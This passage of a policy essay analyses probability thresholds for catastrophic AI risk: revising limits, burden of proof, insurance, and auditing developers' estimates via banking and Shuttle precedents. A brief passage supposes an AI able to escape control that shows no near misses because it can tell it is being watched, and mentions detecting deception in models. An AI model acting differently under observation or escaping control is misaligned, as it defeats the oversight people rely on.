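| A company's risk estimate for a model | The company | At least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, or when events undermine the safety argument |
| The capability levels in a company's safety framework | The company | After an assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt the framework |
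| The Code of Practice | The AI Office, with the companies that sign | After a review at least every two years |
| The compute threshold in the AI Act | The European Commission | At any time, without a new law |

The two-year review comes from the European Commission's *General FAQ*. All four rows concern estimates, proxies or procedures, and EU law has no probability threshold to revise.

Two requirements in the Code would be useful in any system of recalibration. A company has to name in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. Its safety margin must also account for how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company that had repeatedly underestimated its models would need a wider margin.

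Companies' own policies are less developed. Stelling and colleagues found that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, lists near misses among its reasons for adding new thresholds, but has no mechanism for adding newly discovered risks to its risk models. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which auditors monitor a system continuously and revoke its certification immediately if new evidence invalidates the argument that it is safe.

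### Rules that change more slowly than the models

One objection is that governments are too slow to keep revising a number. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, but it will not be fully in effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models after the initial proposal. The AI Office could enforce that chapter only from August 2026, and it sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

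AI development is speeding up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. If the central figure is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress on these tasks in the two years between reviews of the EU Code as it previously made in four.

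Another measure, pretraining loss, has accelerated even more. It describes how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that a version of this measure for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a regulator had set a limit that companies would reach in a year at the old pace, they would have reached it in about seven weeks at the new one.

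OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested similar limits. Each company would promise not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. If companies improved that stage, their models could become more dangerous with no change in the loss, and the regulator would have to replace the proxy as well as adjust the number.

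A regulator can allow for progress between reviews by adding a margin. If the risk from the best models doubles every *d* months and reviews are *T* months apart, the risk grows between reviews by a factor of

2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>.

With a doubling time of six months, the margin must be a factor of 16 if reviews happen every two years, but only 2 if they happen every six months. If progress then becomes twice as fast, the margins must rise to 256 and 4. Frequent reviews therefore protect the public much better against an unexpected acceleration. But they also give developers less time to adapt and weaken fair notice, although the regulator could soften this by publishing its revision formula in advance.

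### Triggers that are themselves hard to measure

A specified event could trigger a review instead, but the regulator has to be able to tell when it has happened. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI.

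METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 spans that trigger. Cotra read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. If so, progress has doubled, but not because AI is automating research. Cotra reports that in a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

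Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator would need the legal power to see such evidence. It would also do better with triggers that people can verify, such as the confirmed theft of a model, than with one that requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

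### Pressure to loosen the limit

Provisional limits are easy to weaken because everyone expects them to change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, compares earlier and later wordings. One framework's threshold used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" this way, so the company no longer has to act on the ability alone. xAI once accepted a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which was a lenient limit but one an outsider could check. The later wording refers instead to general criteria and a margin of security.

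A regulator would face similar pressure, since companies have more data and more staff to argue their case. Companies can also withdraw their signatures from the EU's Code at any time, which gives the AI Office a reason to avoid revisions that would drive them away. Companies that withdrew would still have to comply with the AI Act by other means.

Small changes also add up. If a regulator raised a limit by 10% every year, the limit would be 2.6 times as high after a decade, though no single revision would have attracted much attention. The Code requires companies to keep a log explaining each change to their frameworks, and a regulator could do the same for its own limits. The law could also let the regulator tighten a proxy on its own authority but require parliament's approval to loosen the threshold. Loosening should remain possible, because otherwise a single false alarm could leave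 a needlessly strict rule in place permanently.

If a company asks for a looser limit because five years have passed safely, that record justifies lowering the risk estimate by about 5%, on the assumptions above. To justify a much larger change, the company would need something better, such as a new way to detect deception in its models.

### When the first failure is the last

Recalibration exposes the public to risk while the regulator learns. If the provisional rule allows a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and the regulator takes five years to find a better one, the rule allows a 4.9% chance that the catastrophe comes first. The regulator could not revise the estimate after a catastrophe that caused human extinction.

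This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where a regulator can learn from smaller attacks long before one causes a national disaster. It is strongest for loss of control, because an AI system capable enough to escape might produce no near misses beforehand, particularly if it could tell that people were watching for them.

A government can limit the danger by setting the first threshold stricter than its best estimate requires and relaxing it as evidence arrives. Early mistakes would then mostly delay useful products, and the regulator could reverse them.

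## Making developers bear the uncertainty

When nobody can tell whether a developer meets a threshold, however strict, the burden of proof determines who loses. In the earlier example, competent teams estimated a developer's annual risk at anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, and the limit was 1 in 10,000. The regulator would lose that case if it had to prove a breach, but would win if the developer had to prove compliance.

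The reply avoids premise 1 by making the developer bear the uncertainty. That burden is reasonable because the developer knows most about its own system and makes money from it. Trout (2024) argues that developers alone should be liable for AI disasters, largely because they can prevent them most cheaply.

### Producing evidence and persuading the regulator

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade. Suppose an AI company has to submit a risk assessment before it releases a model, and the 500 pages it submits leave the regulator undecided. The company can release the model if it only had to produce evidence, but not if it also had to persuade the regulator.

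California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to produce evidence. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model. Regulators and critics can examine these frameworks, but a regulator that wanted to enforce a probability threshold would still have to prove a breach from what the company had published.

The law can also apply the burden either before release, through licensing, or after harm, through liability. Under liability, a victim sues and usually has to persuade a court that the company was careless. The disaster has already happened by then, so the court doesn't need a precise estimate of how likely it was. That makes liability much easier to enforce than a probability threshold, provided that someone survives to sue and the company can pay.

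### Drug approval and safety cases

American drug law puts both duties on the company. The company tests a drug on animals and then on progressively larger groups of people, and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA must refuse approval if the results fail to show that the drug is safe, even if they don't show that it is dangerous.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was inadequate. At the time, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, so Kelsey kept sending the application back as incomplete. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the US. Kelsey only had to find that the company hadn't shown the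 drug was safe, and she did so without predicting the birth defects or estimating their probability. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962.

Drug companies can usually meet this burden because the FDA doesn't demand a very low upper bound on risk. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 3/*n* rule gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. The FDA can accept that because the benefits may outweigh the risk, and because it can withdraw the drug if rarer side effects appear later. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is 100,000 times stricter.

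Drug regulators also know what to look for. As Carpenter and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation*, doctors understand liver damage well, so the main unknown is how often a new drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that let people count side effects. Nobody can yet list everything a trial of an AI system should test for.

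A safety case gives the company more freedom in how it persuades the regulator. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator makes an overall claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The regulator must accept the case before the platform can operate.

An AI company might claim that its model adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the annual probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. To support this, it might argue that the model gives novices little help, that a filter blocks dangerous requests, and that thieves couldn't steal the model and run it without the filter. A reviewer who finds one serious gap, such as a filter tested only in English, can reject the company's case without separately estimating the probability of an attack.

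Accepting the case is much harder to justify. The reviewer would have to believe that the evidence supports a figure below 1 in 10,000, and according to premise 3 there is no accepted method for showing that. Putting the burden of proof on developers therefore lets a regulator enforce a refusal, but it doesn't make an approval more reliable than the method used to estimate the risk.

### Two developers with the same estimate

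Suppose two developers, Aster and Birch, each have a median estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the annual probability that their own systems cause a catastrophe. The limit is 1 in 10,000. Aster has studied its systems thoroughly and has a 95% upper bound of 1 in 20,000. Birch knows much less about its systems, and its 95% upper bound is 1 in 100.

| Rule | Aster | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The median must be below the limit | Passes | Passes |
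| The 95% upper bound must be below the limit | Passes | Fails |
| The government must prove that the risk is above the limit | No breach shown | No breach shown |

If the uncertainty follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 1% chance that Aster is over the limit and a 29% chance that Birch is. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so the government would lose against both.

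Birch might complain that it is unfair to treat it differently when its best estimate is the same as Aster's. But there is a 5% chance that Birch's risk is above 1 in 100. That possibility alone adds at least

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000 to the overall probability of a catastrophe, which is five times the limit. The public has good reason to worry more about Birch.

The rules also change Birch's incentive to do research. Suppose it could run a study that would reveal its true risk. Under the median rule, Birch can already release its systems, so the study could only hurt it, with a 29% chance of showing that it is over the limit. If the government has to prove a breach, the study might provide that proof. But under the upper-bound rule, Birch can't release anything until it knows more, and the study gives it a 71% chance of approval.

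Birch could try to make its systems safer instead. If it reduced the risk tenfold without learning anything more about it, its upper bound would fall to 1 in 1,000, which is still too high. It would need a hundredfold reduction to reach the limit. If it left the risk unchanged, it would have to narrow its uncertainty until the upper bound was ten times the median rather than a thousand times.

The result also depends on the confidence level. On the same assumptions, Aster's upper bound is about 1 in 10,300 at 99% confidence, so Aster would just pass. At 99.9%, the level the police wanted in the speeding example, the bound is about 1 in 4,900, so Aster would fail. A parliament that sets the limit should therefore also set the confidence level.

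The upper bound also depends on the analysis being correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Aster's analysis relies on a mistaken theory, and that its risk would be 1 in 100 if so. Aster's 95% upper bound is then 1 in 100, the same as Birch's. To keep a bound close to its original one, Aster would have to persuade the regulator that the chance of such a mistake is below 5%. That would be difficult because people understand advanced AI so poorly.

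### Tegmark and Ball on proving a negative

In late 2025 Max Tegmark debated this approach with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, had just called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely.

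Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and could easily end up banning useful systems, such as one that solved long-standing mathematical problems and sped up science. Tegmark replied that the law only had to name the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. Companies would then have to quantify those harms for independent experts with no money at stake. As with drugs, the requirements would depend on the danger. Translation software would face very few, while the most powerful systems would need a full safety case.

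"You can't prove a negative," Ball answered. The FAA asks a manufacturer for positive statements about parts and processes, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade or how a supplier manages risk, rather than proof that its plane won't crash. Ball doubted that anyone could say what the equivalent statements would be for something as general as AI.

Tegmark thought such details were for the company to decide. In his view, the government wants to know how many hours a plane flies between failures, and lets the company work out how to achieve that. He added that a reactor's designers must by law show that the risk of a meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 per year before they can start building.

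Neither man described the older industries quite accurately. The FAA does use a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures, but it relies on process rules for software. The NRC has declined to make its 1 in 10,000 benchmark a requirement. A probability threshold requires an upper bound on the risk, which engineers establish all the time, rather than proof that a catastrophe is impossible. Ball's objection about proving a negative is therefore much stronger against a limit of 1 in 100 million, which no feasible test can reach, than against a limit of 1 in 100.

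Ball's political objection is harder to answer. He expects a regulator with the power to refuse a model because of extinction risk to come under pressure to refuse models for other reasons, such as job losses, and threatened industries to exploit this. He said he wouldn't support requiring the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but it wouldn't concern him. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. They therefore disagreed less about a narrow burden of proof than about whether it would stay narrow. A law that named one harm and one number would at least be harder to extend to other harms than a law requiring AI to be "safe".

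They also disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. Ball thought that people who want a new approval system must first show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, because OpenAI's o1 model had convinced him that reasoning models could become dangerous in biology and hacking. He hadn't seen comparable evidence about extinction. He thought that if critics could turn their concerns into a test with an acceptable score, the companies would probably run it even if no law required it.

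Tegmark thinks that not knowing how a disaster would happen is a reason for caution. He points out that the makers of thalidomide couldn't have explained in advance how it would harm babies. He badly overstated the drug's American toll, putting it at more than 100,000, but Kelsey's decision supports his argument.

The host asked both men for the probability of an extinction-scale catastrophe if AI development continued for ten years without further regulation. Ball said about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if there was still nothing like the FDA for AI. Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Even Ball's figure would be too high for approval under Russell's limit, because 0.01% over ten years is about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 1,000 times the limit.

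### Asking companies for their numbers

Some researchers would start by making companies publish how large they believe the risk is. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they don't speak for the whole institute. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance that they fail to anticipate, detect or control a dangerous ability. None of the five frameworks described a way to produce such estimates.

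The risks that a company hasn't identified can easily be larger than the ones it has identified. Suppose the scenarios on its list add up to 1 in 100,000 per year. If there is also a 1% chance that it has missed a dangerous ability, and a 1% chance that a missed ability leads to catastrophe that year, the unlisted risk adds 1 in 10,000. The total is then 11 times the figure from the list.

Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's March 2025 framework as an example of a company putting the burden in the wrong place. The framework acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the company didn't understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic could have justified leaving them out with a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage, but not by citing its lack of understanding.

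Critics would dispute any number a company published. Collman and colleagues see this as part of the reason to publish, because outsiders can't correct an estimate they can't see. They would accept a guess if the company updated it as it learned more. They want evidence from companies, not a system of approval, so a company could publish an estimate of 10% and carry on. But they expect honest figures to discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should be doing this work at all.

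Other specialists have doubted that strict rules would work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on a RAND study in which 24 American experts assessed 11 types of measure over three rounds in early 2025. The experts found mandatory safety standards and mandatory audits among the least promising options, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They became more sceptical about the feasibility of most options as the study went on.

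This counts against a burden of proof on developers, which would need a strict mandate. But the participants were judging feasibility as well as desirability, and they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. That forecast already looks less certain, so a low feasibility score from early 2025 is weak evidence about what Congress would pass now. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). A month later, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies.

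### Anthropic's draft bill

The bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would put the burden of persuasion on the government. Independent evaluators would check a company's models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. To block a model, the department would have to make its own case to a federal court. Hashim reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

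The government couldn't block either Aster or Birch under this bill, since it couldn't prove that either was dangerous. It might not even be able to block a developer whose risk it could prove. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk has to be both foreseeable and imminent. A developer with a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would be 100 times over a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the risk in any given month would be only 0.08%, so a judge could reasonably decide that no catastrophe was imminent. The test works much better for an emergency, such as a model that is already helping someone prepare an attack, than for a small but constant risk of an enormous disaster.

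Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defending the draft. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He argues that they should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is open to abuse, but accepts that the standard mustn't be so high that the government can never use the power. Mowshowitz replies that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

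The worry about abuse is reasonable, particularly for a company that had been targeted by an unprecedented use of export control law four months earlier. If developers have to persuade officials, and nobody knows what evidence would be enough, officials can approve the companies they like and refuse the others. A court would have trouble telling an honest refusal from a vindictive one. The government could reduce this danger by publishing in advance what evidence it would accept.

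A law could also divide the burden of proof. The government would first have to prove something it can prove, such as that an independent evaluator had found a model capable of a serious cyberattack. The developer would then have to persuade the court that its safeguards kept the risk below the limit, and the model would stay offline in the meantime. Officials would need evidence to block a model, but they wouldn't have to prove the probability of a disaster.

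Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Cimino said the company was also open to discussing the burden of proof.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead let developers take the risk and make them pay for it. Lawsuits alone won't achieve this for the largest disasters, as Ball conceded in his debate with Tegmark. If someone used OpenAI's model to start a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a small part of their losses.

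This also weakens the company's reasons to be careful. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing that pandemic. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. If it cared only about money, it wouldn't spend $2 billion a year to eliminate the risk.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before anything went wrong. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil argues that insurers would also stake their own capital on their risk assessments, whereas auditors chosen by developers have a conflict of interest.

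Insurers would also charge for uncertainty. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a premium based on the median estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be $10 million a year for both Aster and Birch. But Birch's overall probability is at least 1 in 2,000, so an insurer covering it would expect to pay at least $500 million a year in claims. This would give Birch a strong financial reason to do more research, without a regulator having to find that it had broken a limit.

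However, a rich enough company could pay the premium and accept any level of risk. An insurance requirement would limit the probability of a catastrophe only if insurers refused to cover the most dangerous systems, and they might refuse to cover the others too. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly couldn't buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, according to EconoFact, and insurers often lack the data to predict large losses from AI. If companies needed insurance to release a model, insurers could in effect ban it by refusing to cover it.

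The market may also take too long to develop. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers never developed the means to verify their clients' security well enough to reduce the risk rather than just price it.

Trout proposes that the government provide the insurance itself and charge developers according to their risk. But setting those charges would require a risk estimate for each developer, which the government still lacks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest until a specified disaster happens and then use the investors' money to cover the damage. Each developer would pay a surcharge based on an index of its safety practices. The index would be a proxy for risk, so a company could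 improve its score without becoming safer.

None of these schemes can price the risk of extinction. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either. Bond investors would have no reason to demand extra interest for the risk of extinction, since they would lose everything whether or not they had bought the bond.

Ball (2025) has proposed almost the reverse of compulsory insurance. Developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government oversees, and those certified would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. This would give developers a reason to produce evidence, but if the certifier is wrong, victims would bear more of the losses.

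### Pricing AI disasters like terrorist attacks

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to run an exercise for AI catastrophes similar to its terrorism exercise, in which insurers estimate their losses from a new imaginary attack each year. One year the attack was a car bomb in Atlanta. In 2026, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and they point out that terrorism insurance has a thriving market today, although people considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001.

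The exercise estimates severity but not probability, so it could help a parliament choose a threshold but couldn't show that a developer had broken one. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. If an AI disaster would cost $240 billion and parliament accepted an expected loss of $24 million a year, the limit would be a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year.

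The terrorism programme would be a poor model for making developers pay. Above a certain level, the federal government covers most of the losses, and it often has to recover the money through surcharges on commercial insurance generally. If a government copied this for AI, taxpayers and unrelated businesses would bear much of the uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues propose copying the exercise, which a government could do without the subsidy. They also accept that an AI catastrophe could be far larger than a terrorist attack and could set off others, so the insurers' experience may not carry over.

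### When nobody can meet the burden

If no developer can show that its risk is below the limit, the threshold is in effect a ban. Tegmark accepts this for superintelligence. He doubts that anyone could make a safety case for it yet, and would rather wait 20 years than get it wrong.

Tokson defends this kind of caution with the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Delaying a dangerous technology unnecessarily makes people wait longer for its benefits, but allowing it could kill everyone if the pessimists are right. The rule doesn't require a probability estimate, only a judgment that the chance of catastrophe is more than trivial.

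Maximin is less helpful if delay could also end in catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk. Ball warned that a ban would leave the research to a government-approved monopoly, which could itself be dangerous. Anyone who takes these possibilities seriously has to ask how likely each disaster is, which again requires the missing probabilities.

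A ban can also prevent AI from saving lives. Tegmark believes that self-driving cars could soon save more than a million people a year. Suppose an AI system saved a million lives a year, and its developer could prove that the annual risk of extinction was at most 1 in 100,000. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that is at most 80,000 expected deaths a year, far fewer than the number of lives saved. But the risk the developer had proved the system would not exceed would still be 1,000 times Russell's limit.

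Tegmark answers that people can have self-driving cars and new medicines without superintelligence. This is a strong argument for applying the burden only to the most powerful systems, where a safer alternative offers many of the same benefits. It does not justify applying the same limit to every AI product, and someone still has to decide which systems are powerful enough to count.

Ball also pointed out that researchers can't find out whether a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. A complete ban could prevent developers from ever meeting the burden. Drug law avoids this problem by allowing small trials before large ones, and a government could similarly license experiments on isolated computers. But Collman and colleagues warn that training an AI system can itself be catastrophically dangerous, so the riskiest experiments would need their own safety cases.

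The exact limit makes no difference as long as every developer fails to meet it. If credible estimates of the risk run as high as 1 in 10, the regulator would refuse approval whether the limit was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. A legislature that wants this result should vote openly for a ban, so that the public can debate it as one. The limit becomes useful once research starts to narrow the range of estimates, because developers can use it to work out what they would have to show for the ban to end. "Broad scientific consensus" is a vaguer condition, since it doesn't specify how many scientists have to agree or how safe they have to think the system is.

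## How auditors and courts would check an estimate

An AI system's developer will usually make the first estimate of its risk, whoever carries the burden of proof, because the developer has the system and most of the data. If the developer can sell the system only when the estimated risk is below a legal limit, a low estimate is worth a lot of money, and the developer can get one without lying.

Suppose an honest estimate is 1 in 1,000 per year, the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the estimate is the product of five inputs. If the developer lowers each input by 37%, the product falls tenfold and the system passes. Experts on AI risk disagree by factors of hundreds, so an inspector would have trouble calling any of the five changes unreasonable. The developer could also commission ten honest teams and submit the lowest estimate. If the teams' estimates follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale,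 with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the lowest will typically be about one-thirtieth of the median.

Events are unlikely to expose a developer's underestimate. If the true annual risk is 1 in 1,000 and the developer reports 1 in 100,000, there is still a 99.9% chance that the next year passes without a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues would weaken the incentive to underestimate by letting thresholds inform decisions without determining them, but then the thresholds would not bind anyone.

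### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulators have let companies' own risk estimates determine how strictly a rule applies to them. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under the international rules known as Basel II, large banks could calculate their capital requirement with their own models of how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower probability of default meant a lower requirement.

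Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used data on individual loans in Germany to compare banks' estimated default probabilities with actual default rates. The estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than other loans, although the models rated them as safer. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk but did not report it to the regulator. In a 2021 version of the study, Behn and colleagues report that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

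Researchers could catch the banks because defaults are common. If a bank predicts that 1% of 10,000 loans will default and 1.75% do, it has 175 defaults instead of 100. If the loans default independently, that number would usually vary by only about ten by chance. An AI developer could understate its risk of catastrophe by a factor of 100 without producing any similar evidence of the error.

The interest rates are a more useful precedent because banks revealed what they believed through a decision that would lose them money if they were wrong. A regulator could similarly compare a developer's official estimate with its internal forecasts, its insurance applications and what it tells investors.

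Regulators later limited how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own model. Under the Basel III "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, using the model reduces the capital the bank must hold by $2.2 billion instead of $4 billion.

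The Basel Committee writes these standards, and by October 2025 the floor was in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions, according to the BIS, which hosts the committee. But *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that American regulators have abandoned the floors they once fought to include. The US proposals would allow some use of internal models to calculate market risk (the risk of losses on traded assets), and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the 72.5% floor would not apply to those calculations. Regulators can therefore drop a floor even after agreeing on it internationally.

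An AI regulator could copy the floor. If its standard method put a developer's risk at 1 in 5,000, the developer could use its own model to lower that estimate only to about 1 in 6,900, which would still exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000. The floor would also penalise a developer that really had made its system ten times safer than the standard method assumed. The regulator would first need a standard method that deserved more trust than the developer's. Bank regulators could build theirs from decades of data on defaults.

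### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers had a reason to estimate risk low, because they had a launch schedule to keep and a programme to defend. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 (working engineers) to 1 in 100,000 (management). At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

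Feynman describes in his memoirs how he asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000.

Earlier rocket flights offered better evidence. A safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of them, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might get the rate below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA defended its much lower figure partly on the grounds that the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0", which describes how safe the Shuttle ought to have been.

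The flight record was too short to settle the argument before *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, the first 24 flights still had a 79% chance of all succeeding, so their success was only weak evidence against that estimate. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

Regulators should question engineers separately from their managers. Someone who runs tests on an AI model every day may have a very different estimate from the one in the company's submission, and could give it anonymously. A large gap between the two groups' estimates would be a good reason to look at the inputs, though this questioning wouldn't produce a reliable probability.

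### Checks a regulator could use

The regulator could fix the method in advance, including the scenarios, the sources of data and the formula for combining experts' answers. Developers could then no longer pick the most favourable of ten teams. However, they would still supply many of the inputs, and a mistake in the official method would affect all of them at once.

To make the inputs harder to bias, the regulator could give each step of a scenario to a different assessor. One might estimate the chance that thieves steal a model. Another would assume the theft had happened and estimate the chance that the thieves could run the model without its safeguards. If no assessor knows the limit or the other estimates, none can tell how far to lower their own for the system to pass. Each still needs to know what has already happened in the scenario, because the probability of a step depends on the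 steps before it.

The regulator could also make its own estimate. The NRC keeps its own risk models of American nuclear plants, so it doesn't have to rely on the operators' versions. For AI, a second estimate would be more useful for detecting errors than for helping a court choose a figure, since both figures might be bad. If the two differed by more than a factor of ten, say, inspectors could go through both calculations and find the input responsible.

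Bank supervisors also use backtesting to check models of daily trading losses. A bank estimates the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, it should exceed that loss two or three times. Supervisors accept up to four such days, have doubts about the model at five to nine, and generally presume it is wrong at ten or more, because a correct model would produce that many only about 0.03% of the time.

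Nobody can backtest the probability of extinction, but developers could forecast things that happen more often, such as how many users will get past a filter in the next three months. A developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would lose credibility on the inputs to its risk estimate that nobody can check. Accurate forecasts about filters would be much weaker evidence that the developer was right about loss of control.

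Penalties for misstatement have to be large to work. Suppose a developer gains $5 billion by hiding a bad test result and releasing a model a year early, with a 10% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $50 billion to make this unprofitable, but the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. An order to withdraw the model or personal liability for executives might deter the developer more. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

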